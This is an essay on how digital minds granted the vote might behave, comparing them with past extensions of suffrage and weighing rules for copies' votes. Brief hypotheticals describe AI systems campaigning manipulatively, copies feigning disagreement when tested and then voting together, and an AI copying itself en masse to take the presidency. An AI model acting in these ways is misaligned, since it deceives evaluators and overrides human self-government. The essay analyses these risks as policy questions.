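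Researchers could separate taste from identity by showing a model human prose labelled as AI-written and AI prose labelled as human. If the model's choices followed the labels, group membership would be influencing them. Researchers could then repeat Tajfel's experiment by having the model divide computing time between an anonymous human and an anonymous AI system. If the model accepted less time for the AI system in order to keep that system ahead of the human, it would show the same pattern as the schoolboys. That might only reflect human behaviour in its training text, so researchers would want to see the pattern persist over months and across many kinds of decision.

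Even if AI systems' bias didn't come from a shared identity, it could still cause hostility, because the humans it disadvantaged would notice. If digital employers preferred job applications written by AI, humans who wrote their own would lose work and have good reason to see this as discrimination, whatever its cause. Laurito and colleagues expect that people would then have to pay for AI writing help to avoid a disadvantage, which would also divide humans who could afford the best systems from those who couldn't.

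### Would rights for digital minds become a major issue?

Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 people for *Futures with Digital Minds* in February and March 2025. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad defined digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience and asked respondents to assume that the first would be an AI system created by 2040.

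Fifty respondents estimated how likely it was that digital-mind rights would become one of the five most contentious issues in American politics within ten years of that event. Their median answer was 37.5% and the mean was 43.5%. The middle half of the answers spanned nearly 59 percentage points, so the median does not reflect a consensus.

The respondents also gave a median 40% chance that digital minds would exist by 2040. Multiplying this by the 37.5% gives about a 15% chance that digital minds arrive by then and their rights become a top-five issue within the following decade. Medians don't strictly combine this way, but the estimate is much lower than 37.5% because it doesn't assume that digital minds will exist by 2040. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

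Those who expected a major controversy thought digital minds might campaign for themselves, perhaps manipulatively, and that each side would have an intuitively appealing case. Those who didn't expect one thought wars and job losses would get more attention, or that companies would train AI systems not to ask for rights. Some thought the political left might hesitate at first, because it distrusts the technology industry, but eventually take up the cause.

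| Ten years after the first digital mind | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| Citizens who believe digital minds exist | 60% |
| Citizens who support basic protection from harm | 50% |
| Citizens who support civil rights such as self-ownership | 30% |
| Chance that at least 10,000 digital minds persistently claim civil rights | 70% |

If these forecasts are roughly right, humans will disagree with one another about digital minds well before any digital mind can vote.

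### Friends, colleagues and campaigners

Some humans already have ties to AI systems. One in five American adults under 30 told YouGov that they had had an ongoing friendship with a chatbot (*One in five American adults under 30*). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that one in ten American adults used chatbots for emotional support, while search and work were the most common uses.

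Contact between human groups usually reduces prejudice. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp reviewed 515 studies in 2006 and found that this holds even when the groups lack equal status or a shared goal, though contact works better when they have both. A chatbot and its user don't have equal status, since the user can close the window and the company can change the chatbot's personality at any time. Digital citizens who could resign from a job or end a friendship would be more like the people in those studies.

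Affection doesn't always bring trust. In the YouGov survey, 55% of Americans said they definitely wouldn't let AI represent them in a legal dispute without human oversight. Among those who used AI several times a day, 28% said they had hidden their use from a partner or relative. A secret attachment to AI may soften one person's views, but it won't influence the rest of the family.

People's ties to AI systems have already led to campaigns. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. It restored the model for paying users within days because so many people complained. Most of them were defending something they valued rather than the model's own interests. The United Foundation of AI Rights, a small group, campaigns on behalf of AI systems themselves. The Guardian reported in August 2025 that three humans and seven AIs led it.

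Opponents have had more success in law. Idaho banned personhood for AI, animals and the environment in 2022. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that also covers lakes, land and plants, so legislators evidently had more than AI in mind. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient and prevent them from marrying or owning property. Republicans controlled all three legislatures, which fits the slight conservative lean against AI rights in the AIMS data. But such laws can also serve to stop companies from escaping liability by treating their AI systems as separate legal persons.

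A state with such a law would have to change it before giving digital minds the vote. Humans would have to argue over that change among themselves, and parties might take sides before any digital citizen registered to vote.

### Humans against AI systems, or humans against humans?

The same election could look like either kind of conflict, depending on which side a voter was on. Suppose that all 400 digital citizens and 180 of 600 humans support a new digital right. That is 30% of the humans, the share that the experts forecast for civil rights in general. The right passes by 580 votes to 420. To its supporters, this is a victory for a mixed alliance. But all its opponents are human, and they would have won by 420 to 180 if only humans had voted. They might well conclude that machines had overruled humanity, and fear of becoming a permanent minority could harden that view. Selway's index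 is 0.31, which is low even though the winning side includes 30% of the humans.

Thermometer ratings could show whom the losers actually blamed. With invented numbers, humans who opposed the right might give these ratings:

| Main conflict | Other human opponents | Human supporters | Digital citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans against humans | 75 | 20 | 45 |
| Humans against digital citizens | 75 | 60 | 15 |

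The first pattern seems more likely initially. Humans already disagree about whether AI systems can have experiences, and they have parties, churches and campaign groups to organise the fight. No experiment has yet shown that AI systems have a lasting group identity, although their similar political answers could make it look as if they do. People may also feel more betrayed by humans who side with AI systems than by the systems.

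The second pattern would become more likely if digital citizens started to act as a group, or if a shortage of electricity or jobs forced human supporters of digital rights to choose sides. The earliest warning would be a fall in how warmly these supporters rate digital citizens. If those ratings fell after a winter of power cuts, for example, the alliance might not survive the next election.

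## Checking the forecast against earlier extensions of the vote

Many countries have extended the vote to new groups of humans, often after opponents warned that the newcomers would vote as a bloc. We can compare those warnings with how the newcomers actually voted. The comparison covers only voting patterns, because governments wronged women and freed slaves by excluding them, whereas nobody yet knows whether any digital mind has interests.

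The forecast so far is that digital citizens would vote together when their survival or running costs were at stake, and might divide on much else. If threats and shared interests hold a bloc together, new voters should be much more united when their rights are in danger than when their rights are secure. American women after 1920 and Black American men after 1867 differed in how secure their rights were.

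### American women after 1920

The Nineteenth Amendment nearly doubled the American electorate, and people disagreed about how women would vote. *Counting Women's Ballots* (Corder and Wolbrecht, 2016) recounts that the liquor industry feared women would vote for prohibition, others expected them to favour Republicans or reformers, and many thought wives would copy their husbands.

The 1920 election seemed to show that women were a Republican bloc. The Democratic candidate for president won 9.1 million votes, the same as in 1916, while the Republican vote rose from 8.5 million to 16.1 million. But those totals are possible even if men and women voted identically. About one-third of women and two-thirds of men voted, according to Smithsonian Magazine, so women cast roughly one vote in three. If the Democrats received 36% of the two-party vote from each sex, the numbers work out like this:

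| Votes in 1920 (millions) | Democratic | Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 6.1 | 10.7 |
| Women | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Total | 9.1 | 16.1 |

On these figures, the Democrats lost about three million male votes and gained about the same number from women.

Officials usually counted men's and women's ballots together, and there were no reliable polls. Corder and Wolbrecht therefore used local election returns and census data to estimate how each sex had voted in ten states, and checked their method against Illinois, which had counted women's ballots separately. They found that women were no more likely than men to vote Republican nationally, but were more likely to do so in the Midwest, where the party already dominated. In 1924 women were no more likely than men to vote for Robert La Follette, the Progressive candidate many had expected them to support.

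Women's turnout varied far more than their choice of party. In 1920, more than 55% of women voted in Kentucky, but fewer than 5% did in Virginia. Corder and Wolbrecht attribute such differences to close contests, which brought women to the polls, and restrictive voting laws, which kept them away. Wolbrecht and Corder (2020), in *Turning Rights into Ballots*, add that the amendment banned discrimination by sex but made no official responsible for ensuring that women could vote. Southern states continued to exclude most Black women, as they did Black men.

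Men and women did eventually divide by party, but it took about sixty years. *A Century of the American Woman Voter* (Cascio and Shenhav, 2020) found that men and women were about equally likely to identify as Democrats in the late 1940s, but that by 2017 women were almost 12 percentage points more likely to. Women's opinions on policy had not moved much relative to men's, but the parties had moved apart, so differences of opinion that had once mattered little now affected which party people chose. Even so, a gap of that size would score about 0.88 on Selway's index, so sex remains a weak guide to party.

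### Influence without a bloc

Women could still punish particular politicians without favouring either party. In *The Electoral Impact of Newly Enfranchised Groups*, the political scientist Mona Morgan-Collins compared how members of Congress fared in 1918 and 1920 in counties with different proportions of women. She scored each member by the share of progressive bills they had supported, on matters such as child labour, clean milk and women's suffrage.

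In states where the suffrage movement had many members, conservatives did worse in counties with more women. If a member's score was 12 points below average, their vote share was about 2.2 points lower in a county with ten percentage points more women. About a third of members in those states, from both parties, lost votes in this way, and the effect lasted until at least the second election. Morgan-Collins found no such effect where the movement was weaker. She suggests that women needed an organisation to identify their shared interests and tell them how their representatives had voted.

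She chose the dividing line between strong and weak movements by trying several and using the first that gave a significant result, which makes a chance finding more likely. But ten tests on elections in which no new women had joined the electorate showed no similar pattern.

Politicians may also have responded to a women's voting bloc that they only expected to form. In 1921 Congress passed the Sheppard–Towner Act, which funded health education for mothers, by 279 votes to 39 in the House and 63 to 7 in the Senate. *Women's Organizing after Suffrage* (Dukich, 2014) quotes a senator who thought his colleagues would have rejected the bill in a secret vote. The programme had funding for seven years. UC Santa Barbara's *Suffrage and Beyond* reports that some historians think women had more power as a bloc before 1920, while politicians could only guess how women would vote.

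The effects on policy could still be large. Grant Miller's *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008) found that local spending on public health rose suddenly after states gave women the vote, and that child mortality fell by 8–15%. The fall was confined to deaths from infectious diseases that better hygiene could prevent, which makes it more likely that the spending was responsible. The children were men's as much as women's, so men benefited too. Digital citizens who used their votes to secure a more reliable power grid might similarly change policy a great deal without making humans worse off.

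### Black men during Reconstruction

Reconstruction was the period after the American Civil War when Congress tried to rebuild the South without slavery. In 1867 Congress required ten southern states to let Black men vote for delegates who would write new state constitutions. About 700,000 Black men registered, most of them recently freed from slavery. President Andrew Johnson warned of "negro domination", while some planters expected to tell their former slaves how to vote.

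The planters were wrong, and Johnson was right only that Black men would vote together. According to Eric Foner's *Reconstruction* (1988), turnout among registered Black men that autumn ranged from about 70% in Georgia to nearly 90% in Virginia, and almost all who voted supported the Republican side. But they did not dominate the South. South Carolina was the only state where Black members ever held a majority in a legislative chamber. The new governments also set up public schools for both white and Black children.

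Black voters had strong reasons to vote the same way. Republicans had ended slavery and given them the vote, while Democrats campaigned in 1868 with the slogan "This is a white man's country". A Black farmer who thought Republican taxes were too high had no acceptable alternative. Most freed people also lived in the same region, worked land they didn't own, and wanted schools and fair labour contracts. The Union League, a Republican organisation, held meetings to explain the issues, and neighbours often shunned Black men who voted Democratic.

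Suppose a southern state had equal numbers of Black and white voters, and 95% of the Black voters and 15% of the white voters chose the Republicans. Selway's index would be 0.20, almost the same as for the imaginary vote on data-centre electricity. But Black voters could not have produced this division by themselves, because it also required most white voters to vote the other way.

There were no polls in this period either, but registrars recorded voters' race, the parties printed their own easily recognised ballots, and witnesses testified to Congress. Because of violence, the official returns are sometimes a misleading guide to which party freed people supported. In St. Landry Parish, Louisiana, Republicans won in the spring of 1868. That autumn white attackers killed scores of Black residents, and in November the Democrats received every vote in the parish.

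### How Black voters lost the vote, and how long their unity lasted

Black voters were less rigidly united where race was not the only issue between the parties. In Virginia, Black Republicans joined white farmers in the Readjuster Party, which wanted to pay less of the state's old debt and spend more on schools. It won the legislature in 1879 but lost it in 1883, after a campaign in which Democrats appealed to white voters' racial fears and a deadly riot broke out in Danville. The party was a cross-cutting alliance of the kind Lipset admired, and the Democrats broke it by making race a bigger issue than the debt.

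The federal government stopped using troops to protect southern Republican governments in 1877. Many Black men continued to vote, so from 1890 southern Democrats wrote poll taxes and literacy tests into state constitutions, and officials could decide who passed the tests. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900. Violence also continued. In 1898 a white mob in Wilmington, North Carolina, killed Black residents and forced the elected city government, which included Black members, to resign. As Cascio and Shenhav note, the main legal barriers lasted until the Twenty-Fourth Amendment of 1964, which banned poll taxes in federal elections, and the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

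Black American voters stayed largely united even when they switched parties. Most Black Americans who could vote stayed with the Republicans until the early 1930s, but around 70% voted for Franklin Roosevelt, a Democrat, in 1936. Large majorities have supported Democrats ever since, including after the Voting Rights Act. In *Steadfast Democrats* (2020), Ismail White and Chryl Laird argue that social pressure within Black communities helps to maintain this support. In an earlier experiment, they and a colleague offered Black students money to direct campaign donations to the other side, and found that students were less likely to accept when other Black students would know. So if digital citizens united against an early threat, they might stay united after it had passed.

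### British reforms and New Zealand's resident voters

Other countries' experience suggests that unity like that of Black voters during Reconstruction is not what usually follows when a country adds voters.

| | Britain, 1867 | Britain, 1918 | New Zealand, 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New voters | About a million men in England and Wales, mostly urban workers | About 8.4 million women over 30 | Permanent residents of any nationality |
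| Opponents' prediction | Workers would vote in "one compact mass" against property, as the politician Robert Lowe put it | Women would outnumber men and impose their own policies | The change attracted little debate |
| How they voted | Liberals won in 1868 and Conservatives in 1874 | Split among the parties, and a short-lived Women's Party won no seats | Differently by origin: Pacific voters mostly favour Labour, while Chinese voters lean more towards National |
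| How long unity lasted | Workers were never united, though class voting grew after the Labour Party's foundation in 1900 | A slight Conservative lean lasted for decades | None is apparent |
| Evidence | Constituency results, and public records of individual votes until the secret ballot of 1872 | Election results, then surveys from the 1940s | Surveys, which include few non-citizens |

British workers waited 33 years for a large party of their own, and even in the 1950s about a third of them voted Conservative. The voting gap between American men and women also grew slowly. Both cases suggest that the first few elections would be a poor test of whether digital citizens will form a bloc, since a party might organise them decades later.

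### Why governments extend the vote

The reasons for extending the vote affect who receives it, so they may also affect how united the new voters are.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites share power to prevent a revolution. The elite could offer money instead, but workers wouldn't believe a promise to keep paying after the danger had passed. Suppose workers can organise a serious revolt in one year out of five, and success would be worth 30 units to them. The elite can afford to pay 10 units a year but has no reason to pay in the four quiet years. Workers therefore expect only 10 units from the promise, less than the 30 they would gain by revolting. If they have the vote, they can tax the elite 10 units every year, or 50 over five years, so they have no reason to revolt.

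In 1866 protesters broke down the railings of Hyde Park in London after the government banned a meeting about reform, and Parliament extended the vote the following year. But a Conservative government passed that reform, partly to beat the Liberals, so fear of revolt does not fully explain the change.

Threats of revolt explain women's suffrage even less well. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, points out that women did not take up arms against the state. She argues that in countries where some men could already vote, politicians supported suffrage when they faced strong competition and believed women would help their party. A women's movement gave them information about likely voters and a way to reach them. Across 32 countries, the leaders in power when women won the vote were almost evenly divided among left, centre and right. In Chile, for example, conservatives hoped for support from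 devout Catholic women.

Digital citizens might likewise gain the vote because they threatened to stop work in power stations and hospitals, or because a party expected to win with their support. In the first case, they would enter politics already organised. In the second, they might look like a partisan bloc because the party had chosen to admit the digital minds most likely to vote for it. The party's opponents would then have the same reason to reverse the decision that Southern Democrats had to disenfranchise Black Republicans.

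The Nineteenth Amendment is better evidence of how a whole group votes because it applied to every state, including those whose politicians expected to lose from it. If one party chose which digital citizens could vote, the election would be much weaker evidence of how all of them would vote.

### Which pattern would digital citizens follow?

Women lived in the same households as men and belonged to every class. In most counties in Morgan-Collins's data, they made up 45% to 50% of adults. A wife and husband might disagree about prohibition, but they usually shared an income, a religion and a local school. Freed people, by contrast, had poverty, a region and a continuing threat to their rights in common. Digital citizens could resemble either group, depending largely on who owned their hardware and where they lived.

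| Question | Closer to women after 1920 | Closer to freed people |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the hardware? | Many digital citizens own it or can easily move | A few companies own it and can evict them |
| Where do they live? | In every region, with jobs alongside humans | In a few data-centre districts |
| Are their rights secure? | All major parties accept their vote | One party promises to take it away |
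| How unequal are their incomes? | About as unequal as human incomes | Nearly all are poor |

For residence, suppose a country has 600 human and 400 digital voters in ten equal districts. If digital citizens live everywhere in the same proportion, each district has 60 humans and 40 digital citizens, and a candidate can rarely afford to ignore either group. If they all live in four districts, candidates there need no human votes and candidates in the other six need no digital ones. (For a citizen that can move between data centres in seconds, the law would have to define where it lives.)

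Ownership could make digital citizens vote as their hosts wanted for fear of being switched off, much as planters had hoped to direct the votes of their former slaves. It could also lead digital citizens to unite against their hosts, as Black voters did while federal troops gave them some protection. When that protection ended, landlords and armed groups could more easily control or prevent Black votes. A secret ballot and a ban on hosts evicting digital citizens for political reasons would therefore reduce the hosts' power, though digital citizens might use their new freedom to vote as a bloc.

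The security of digital citizens' rights may matter more than ownership or residence, since a threat to their vote could outweigh their other alliances. If all the major parties accepted that vote, digital citizens could choose between them on issues such as taxes or schools. Human politicians would therefore help determine whether digital citizens formed the voting bloc those politicians feared.

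### Where the comparison fails

A party could try to persuade women or freed people, but it could not design their preferences before they voted, as a developer might with an AI system. Digital citizens could also be copied, so their number could double overnight, which was impossible for either earlier group. The American government knew roughly how many women would join the electorate in 1920.

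Uncertainty about moral status is a more direct problem for the forecast. Opponents often denied that women or Black people were fit to vote, but these were human beings whose capacity to suffer was never in serious doubt. Even after a digital citizen had voted for twenty years, informed people might still disagree about whether it feels anything. New research could persuade many voters that some digital citizens had no interests to protect, and those citizens might lose the vote without anyone acting in bad faith. This risk would give all digital citizens a reason to unite, so in this respect they would be closer to freed people, however well off they were.

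### Admitting voters in stages

Governments often gave women the vote in stages. Before 1920, according to Cascio and Shenhav, 15 American states gave women equal voting rights and another 24 gave them partial rights, for example in school board elections. In 1907, Norway began with women who met a property requirement, and Britain didn't give women the vote on the same terms as men until 1928. New Zealand gives noncitizens partial rights too, letting permanent residents vote but generally requiring candidates for Parliament to be citizens.

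Teele notes that local elections let politicians observe how women voted before extending their voting rights further. A country could similarly begin by letting digital citizens vote for city councils and school boards. The country would learn whether they divided over the airport, but probably not whether they would unite over a national law on deletion. A local trial could therefore understate how much they would vote as a bloc in a national election.

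The choice of whom to admit first can also distort the result. Teele explains that conservative parties often insisted on admitting only women likely to support them. A country that began with digital citizens who owned their hardware would learn little about those who rented it. Choosing the first voters by lottery from everyone who qualified would give a fairer sample and make it harder for a party to select its own supporters.

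Admitting digital citizens in stages can also create the unity among them that the stages are meant to test for. Those who could vote but not hold office, or who had no date for full membership, would share a grievance whatever their jobs or incomes. A law that set the date in advance would weaken that grievance, as long as the first group's votes could not change the date. Otherwise, every election in the trial period would be partly about whether to admit the rest.

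## Counting voters who can be copied

A large group has little effect on an election if its members split evenly. But a group's size can also affect whether it splits, because politicians decide whom to organise and whom to campaign against partly by counting the votes they would gain. Human groups grow slowly enough for parties to plan around them, while digital citizens could multiply between one election and the next.

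### Why the size of a group matters

In 1891 the British South Africa Company drew an administrative boundary through the lands of the Chewa and Tumbuka peoples. It is now the border between Zambia and Malawi, so researchers can compare how the same two groups get on in different countries. In *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference*, Posner (2004) surveyed 180 people in four villages, one Chewa and one Tumbuka on each side of the border. Each village was within 15 kilometres of its counterpart in the other country. People in both countries described the same cultural differences. For example, Tumbuka parents traditionally ask a daughter's suitor for seven cows, while Chewa parents ask for a chicken. But these differences mattered much more to Malawians.

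| | Malawi | Zambia |
|---|---|---|
| Chewa share of the population | 28% | 7% |
| Tumbuka share of the population | 12% | 4% |
| Would not vote for a president from the other group | 45% | 24% |
| Would not marry someone from the other group | 55% | 24% |

Posner argues that the Chewa and the Tumbuka are each large enough in Malawi to be useful to a politician who wants national power. In Zambia neither is, so politicians appeal to them together as "Easterners", who make up just over 20% of the country. In 1991 Zambia's president, Kenneth Kaunda, won 75% of the vote in two mainly Chewa districts and 81% in two mainly Tumbuka ones, but only 16% outside Eastern Province. Three years later in Malawi, the Chewa and the Tumbuka voted almost without exception for rival parties.

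Other explanations fit less well. Both countries were British colonies with the same electoral rules, and the same missionary societies had given the Tumbuka better schools on both sides of the border. Malawi's president, Hastings Banda, did favour his fellow Chewa, but that doesn't explain why he set them against the Tumbuka in particular. Banda also tried to make his group larger. He toured other regions telling people that they were really Chewa, and reportedly had a linguist dismissed for writing that the official figures for Chewa speakers were too high.

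A comparison of two countries can't establish a general rule, and Posner doesn't claim that group size is always the most important factor. Size also explains voting better than it explains marriage. Still, the comparison suggests that a party would treat digital citizens differently at 4% of the electorate than at 28%. At 4%, it might include them in a larger coalition of renters or city-dwellers. At 28%, they would be worth organising or campaigning against. If they became a large majority, politicians might lose interest in the human/digital divide and start setting one group of digital citizens against another.

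### From 10,000 to 200 million

Suppose a country has 200 million human voters and 10,000 digital citizens, and the number of digital citizens doubles every three months. To match the humans, the digital citizens must multiply 20,000-fold, which takes about 14.3 doublings, or 43 months.

| Months | Digital citizens | Share of all voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.005% |
| 12 | 160,000 | 0.08% |
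| 24 | 2.6 million | 1.3% |
| 36 | 41 million | 17% |
| 42 | 164 million | 45% |
| 45 | 328 million | 62% |

For two years, digital voters would barely show up in a national poll. Their share of the electorate would then rise from 4% to 28% in less than ten months. Starting with 100 digital citizens instead of 10,000 would delay this by only 20 months.

Digital citizens could also decide an election long before they were a majority. In 2020 Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by a total of about 43,000 votes. Had he lost all three, he would have tied with Donald Trump in the electoral college. At this rate of growth, 10,000 digital citizens would become more than 43,000 in a little over six months.

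Growth like this can't continue for long, because every running mind needs hardware and electricity. Shulman and Bostrom expect rapid growth for as long as new hardware earns back its cost, but give no figures. Suppose, as a rough guide, that digital citizens run on chips that each cost $25,000 and draw 700 watts. If each citizen needed one chip, 200 million citizens would need $5 trillion of chips and 140 gigawatts, about three times the average power used by all the world's data centres in 2024. If 100 citizens could share a chip, the chips would cost $50 billion and one large nuclear power station could run them. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

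Hardware limits how many digital citizens can run at once, but not how many can exist, because someone could store most of them and wake them in turn. Schwitzgebel, in *New in Draft: Strange Intelligence*, points out that running copies at a tenth or a hundredth of normal speed would also save money. If being awake for an hour on election day were enough to vote, a small data centre could supply a large electorate, so a country would need to set a minimum running time for voters.

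### How people react to becoming a minority

Human voters might react to the 43-month forecast well before it came true. *On the Precipice of a "Majority-Minority" America*, a 2014 paper by the psychologists Maureen Craig and Jennifer Richeson, describes four experiments with white Americans. In three of them, some participants read that white people were likely to become a minority of the population by 2042, while others read about a different topic. Those who read the projection gave more conservative answers on policy questions, even those with little connection to race, such as defence spending. Fear of losing status seemed to be the reason, since the effect weakened when the text added that white Americans would probably stay richer than other groups.

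In 2018 Craig and Richeson reported a similar shift among Black and Asian Americans who had read about the growth of the Hispanic population, so members of minorities can react this way too. Xanni Brown, Julian Rucker and Richeson found in 2022 that white Americans' reactions depended on their ideology, with conservatives more likely than liberals to feel threatened. All these experiments measured opinions soon after people had read a short text, so they are weak evidence of how anyone would vote years later.

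The way a forecast classifies people also matters. Dowell Myers and Morris Levy found in 2018 that white readers were less anxious and angry when a news story described the same population trends in terms of intermarriage and a broadening white majority. Classifying emulations as human could change the human/digital forecast in the same way. If emulations stayed at half of all digital citizens and the forecast counted them as human, AI systems would never outnumber everyone else, however fast the digital population grew.

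### The right to copy and the right to vote

In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, Calo (2015) describes a "Copy or Vote Paradox", in which an AI system announces that it is self-aware and nobody can prove it wrong. It claims the right to copy itself, citing *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), in which the American Supreme Court called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man". The copies then want to be counted when seats in Congress are apportioned, and eventually to vote. Calo thinks that granting both rights would overwhelm the system of government, and asks which one we should take away. He doubts that AI will ever think like people, and uses the puzzle to illustrate how much harder conscious machines would be for the law than most scholars assume.

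The choice may not be so stark. A limit of one copy a year would interfere with reproduction much less than the law in *Skinner*, which let Oklahoma sterilise certain repeat offenders. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what rules we would accept for ourselves. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, most countries would probably restrict its use, so similar restrictions on digital minds would be hard to call discrimination.

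In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman tentatively make a more general claim: once minds that "reliably support any cause" can be mass-produced, a society must either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Copying would be a faster and more reliable way to gain votes than having children. Parents who wanted more votes for their party would have to wait eighteen years, and their child might not share their politics, whereas the makers of an adult copy could test its opinions before making it. Mass production would also dilute the votes of digital citizens who never copied themselves, which gives them another reason, in addition to competition for jobs, to support limits on copying.

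### Who would create the voters?

The doubling calculation treats digital citizens as one group that grows by itself, but someone has to pay for each new mind. If 100 minds can share a $25,000 chip, the hardware for 43,000 voters costs about $11 million. Campaigns and outside groups spent around $14 billion on the 2020 American federal elections, so digital voters would be very cheap for a party that could legally create them.

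If one party can create digital voters cheaply, its rivals can too. Suppose two parties have 100 million human supporters each, and each can create 10 million loyal copies at $250 apiece. A party that does this alone wins. If both do it, they are tied again and each has spent $2.5 billion. Both would gain from a ban, but only if each could check the other's data centres. Humans and digital citizens would divide between the parties in the same proportions, so Selway's index for the human/digital divide would be 1. The main conflict would be between the sponsors. The same could happen if one company created voters to block a tax and a competitor created voters to pass it.

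Sponsors might not keep control of these voters. A copy created to win one election could vote in the next ten, and might turn against its sponsor over wages or deletion. A cautious sponsor would therefore prefer voters who depended on it for their hardware.

Something similar may have happened with human voters in Sabah, a Malaysian state on Borneo. Its population grew from about 650,000 in 1970 to 3.2 million in 2010, partly through immigration from the Philippines and Indonesia. Critics allege that officials gave identity cards to Muslim immigrants so that they would vote for the parties governing Malaysia, in a scheme known as Project IC. In 2001 a judge annulled a state election result in the constituency of Likas because the electoral roll included illegal voters. A royal commission concluded in 2014 that the scheme had probably existed, but it blamed corrupt officials and brokers seeking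 money, not any political party. Many Sabahans resent the immigrants as well as the politicians. Digital citizens might likewise get much of the blame for a contest between their sponsors.

### Rules that would reduce the reward for copying

A country could respond by changing how it counts votes or by restricting who can make new voters. Either response would encourage some other behaviour and treat someone unfairly.

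| Rule | What it encourages | How to evade it | Whom it wrongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for each copy lineage (an original and all its copies) | Founding new lineages | Alter each copy slightly and register it as a new mind | Copies whose opinions have diverged |
| A vote shared between the original and its copies | Copying only by those who don't value their vote | Hide the connection between copies | Copies created with a fraction of a vote |
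| A quota on copies | Lobbying for permits, or buying them up | Copy in secret or abroad | Citizens who can't get a permit |
| A bond to cover each copy's upkeep | Looking for a rich sponsor | Borrow the money from a party or company | Poor digital citizens |
| A waiting period before voting | Copying years in advance | Store copies until they qualify | Mature minds treated as children |
| A fixed share of votes for each group | Copying to gain on others in the same group | Register with the other group | Members of the faster-growing group |

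Shulman and Bostrom suggest, among other options, that copies share the original's vote, which removes any voting advantage from copying. But if the country begins with 10,000 digital citizens, their descendants will have only 10,000 votes in total, even when they number 200 million. After ten doublings, each has 1/1,024 of a vote. A human child, by contrast, eventually gets a full vote without reducing its parents' votes. Allowing one vote per lineage gives the same total. Either rule would work better in a country where millions of emulated people had each founded a lineage.

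Quotas have to apply to the whole digital population. Schwitzgebel notes that if every AI person could divide once a year, their number could still double annually and grow roughly a thousandfold in a decade. The original 10,000 would overtake 200 million humans in just over 14 years. If the law instead limited total growth to 20% a year, overtaking them would take 54 years.

A bond would protect the welfare budget more than it would protect elections. If a digital citizen's upkeep is $101 a year, as assumed earlier, and interest is 3%, a bond of about $3,400 would support a copy indefinitely. Bonds for 43,000 copies would cost about $145 million, or 1% of what campaigns spent in 2020.

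Waiting periods would stop a billionaire from creating a million voters in October for an election in November, but not anyone willing to wait. The blog post *Voting Rights and Reproductive Rights for Artificial Intelligences* imagines a 17-year-old AI that makes 250 million copies of itself, waits eighteen years for them to reach voting age, and wins the presidency even though every human votes against it. Other AIs might copy themselves in self-defence. Long waits would also leave most digital citizens without a vote, giving them a shared grievance. If their number doubled every year and the wait was seven years, only one in 128 could vote.

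Fixed shares would end the race between humans and digital citizens to outnumber each other, but would make the division between them official. Guaranteeing each group a share of government posts has the same problem.

A limit on total growth, with permits issued by lottery, seems the least bad of these rules. It applies before a copy is made, so no citizen would have only a fraction of a vote. The limit would be controversial, since a low one would keep digital citizens a small minority for generations. It would also require inspections of private computers. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need these inspections anyway, to protect digital minds from people who might imprison or abuse them. They suggest that the inspector could be a digital mind that reports any crimes and then erases its other memories of the visit.

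Some people would still make illegal copies. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of these copies, to discourage people from making them. That would punish a copy for something its creator did. Taking away the creator's vote instead would be fairer, but it wouldn't deter someone who stood to gain a thousand votes by making copies.

### When copies grow apart

Suppose a digital translator called Iris makes four copies of herself. At first, the five of them agree on 98% of a long list of ballot questions. Ten years later, two work in a hospital, one manages a farm, one teaches, and one rents out hardware she owns to other digital citizens. They now agree on only 65% of the questions. By the formula used earlier for correlated voters, they were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters at first and about 2.3 now. When the country votes on a cap on hardware rents,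 the one who rents out hardware opposes it and the other four support it.

| Rule | Votes for the cap | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
| A full vote each | 4 | 1 |
| One vote for the lineage, decided by majority | 1 | 0 |
| One vote shared equally | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2.3 votes shared equally | 1.8 | 0.5 |

One vote per lineage is especially hard on the landlord, because the only vote she shares in goes to the other side. Weighting votes by independence would be a compromise, but copies could easily cheat by pretending to disagree when researchers tested them and then voting together in a secret ballot. The weighting would also penalise people for sincerely agreeing, which no democracy does to married couples or identical twins.

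In the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, Sebo argues that whether similar voters should count for less depends on what voting is for. Five copies who reason identically contribute little more than one would if the aim is to find the truth by collecting many perspectives, but each counts in full if the aim is to add up preferences. Existing democracies mostly follow the second view, since they don't ask voters to show that their opinions are original.

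A country could weight copies' votes by time instead of opinions. Iris's copies might start with a fifth of a vote each and reach a full vote after ten years of separate life. Schwitzgebel offers some support for this in discussing how bad it would be for a duplicate to die. After twenty years, the deaths of even two duplicates with almost the same personality might count as separate losses, because each would have had relationships with different people. But anyone willing to plan ten years ahead could still create voters, so the country would also need to limit the total growth in their number.

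### Who does the counting?

All these rules require an official count, and a count that distributes power is hard to keep out of politics. Lebanon held its last official census in 1932, under French rule, and it showed a slight Christian majority. Rania Maktabi's *The Lebanese Census of 1932 Revisited* (1999) argues that the result depended on whom officials treated as Lebanese. They included many emigrants, most of them Christian, and left out some residents, many of them Muslim. From 1943 Christians had six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims. A 1989 agreement made the numbers equal, but no government has risked another census. When a 1994 decree naturalised more than 150,000 people, most of them Muslim, Christian groups challenged it in court.

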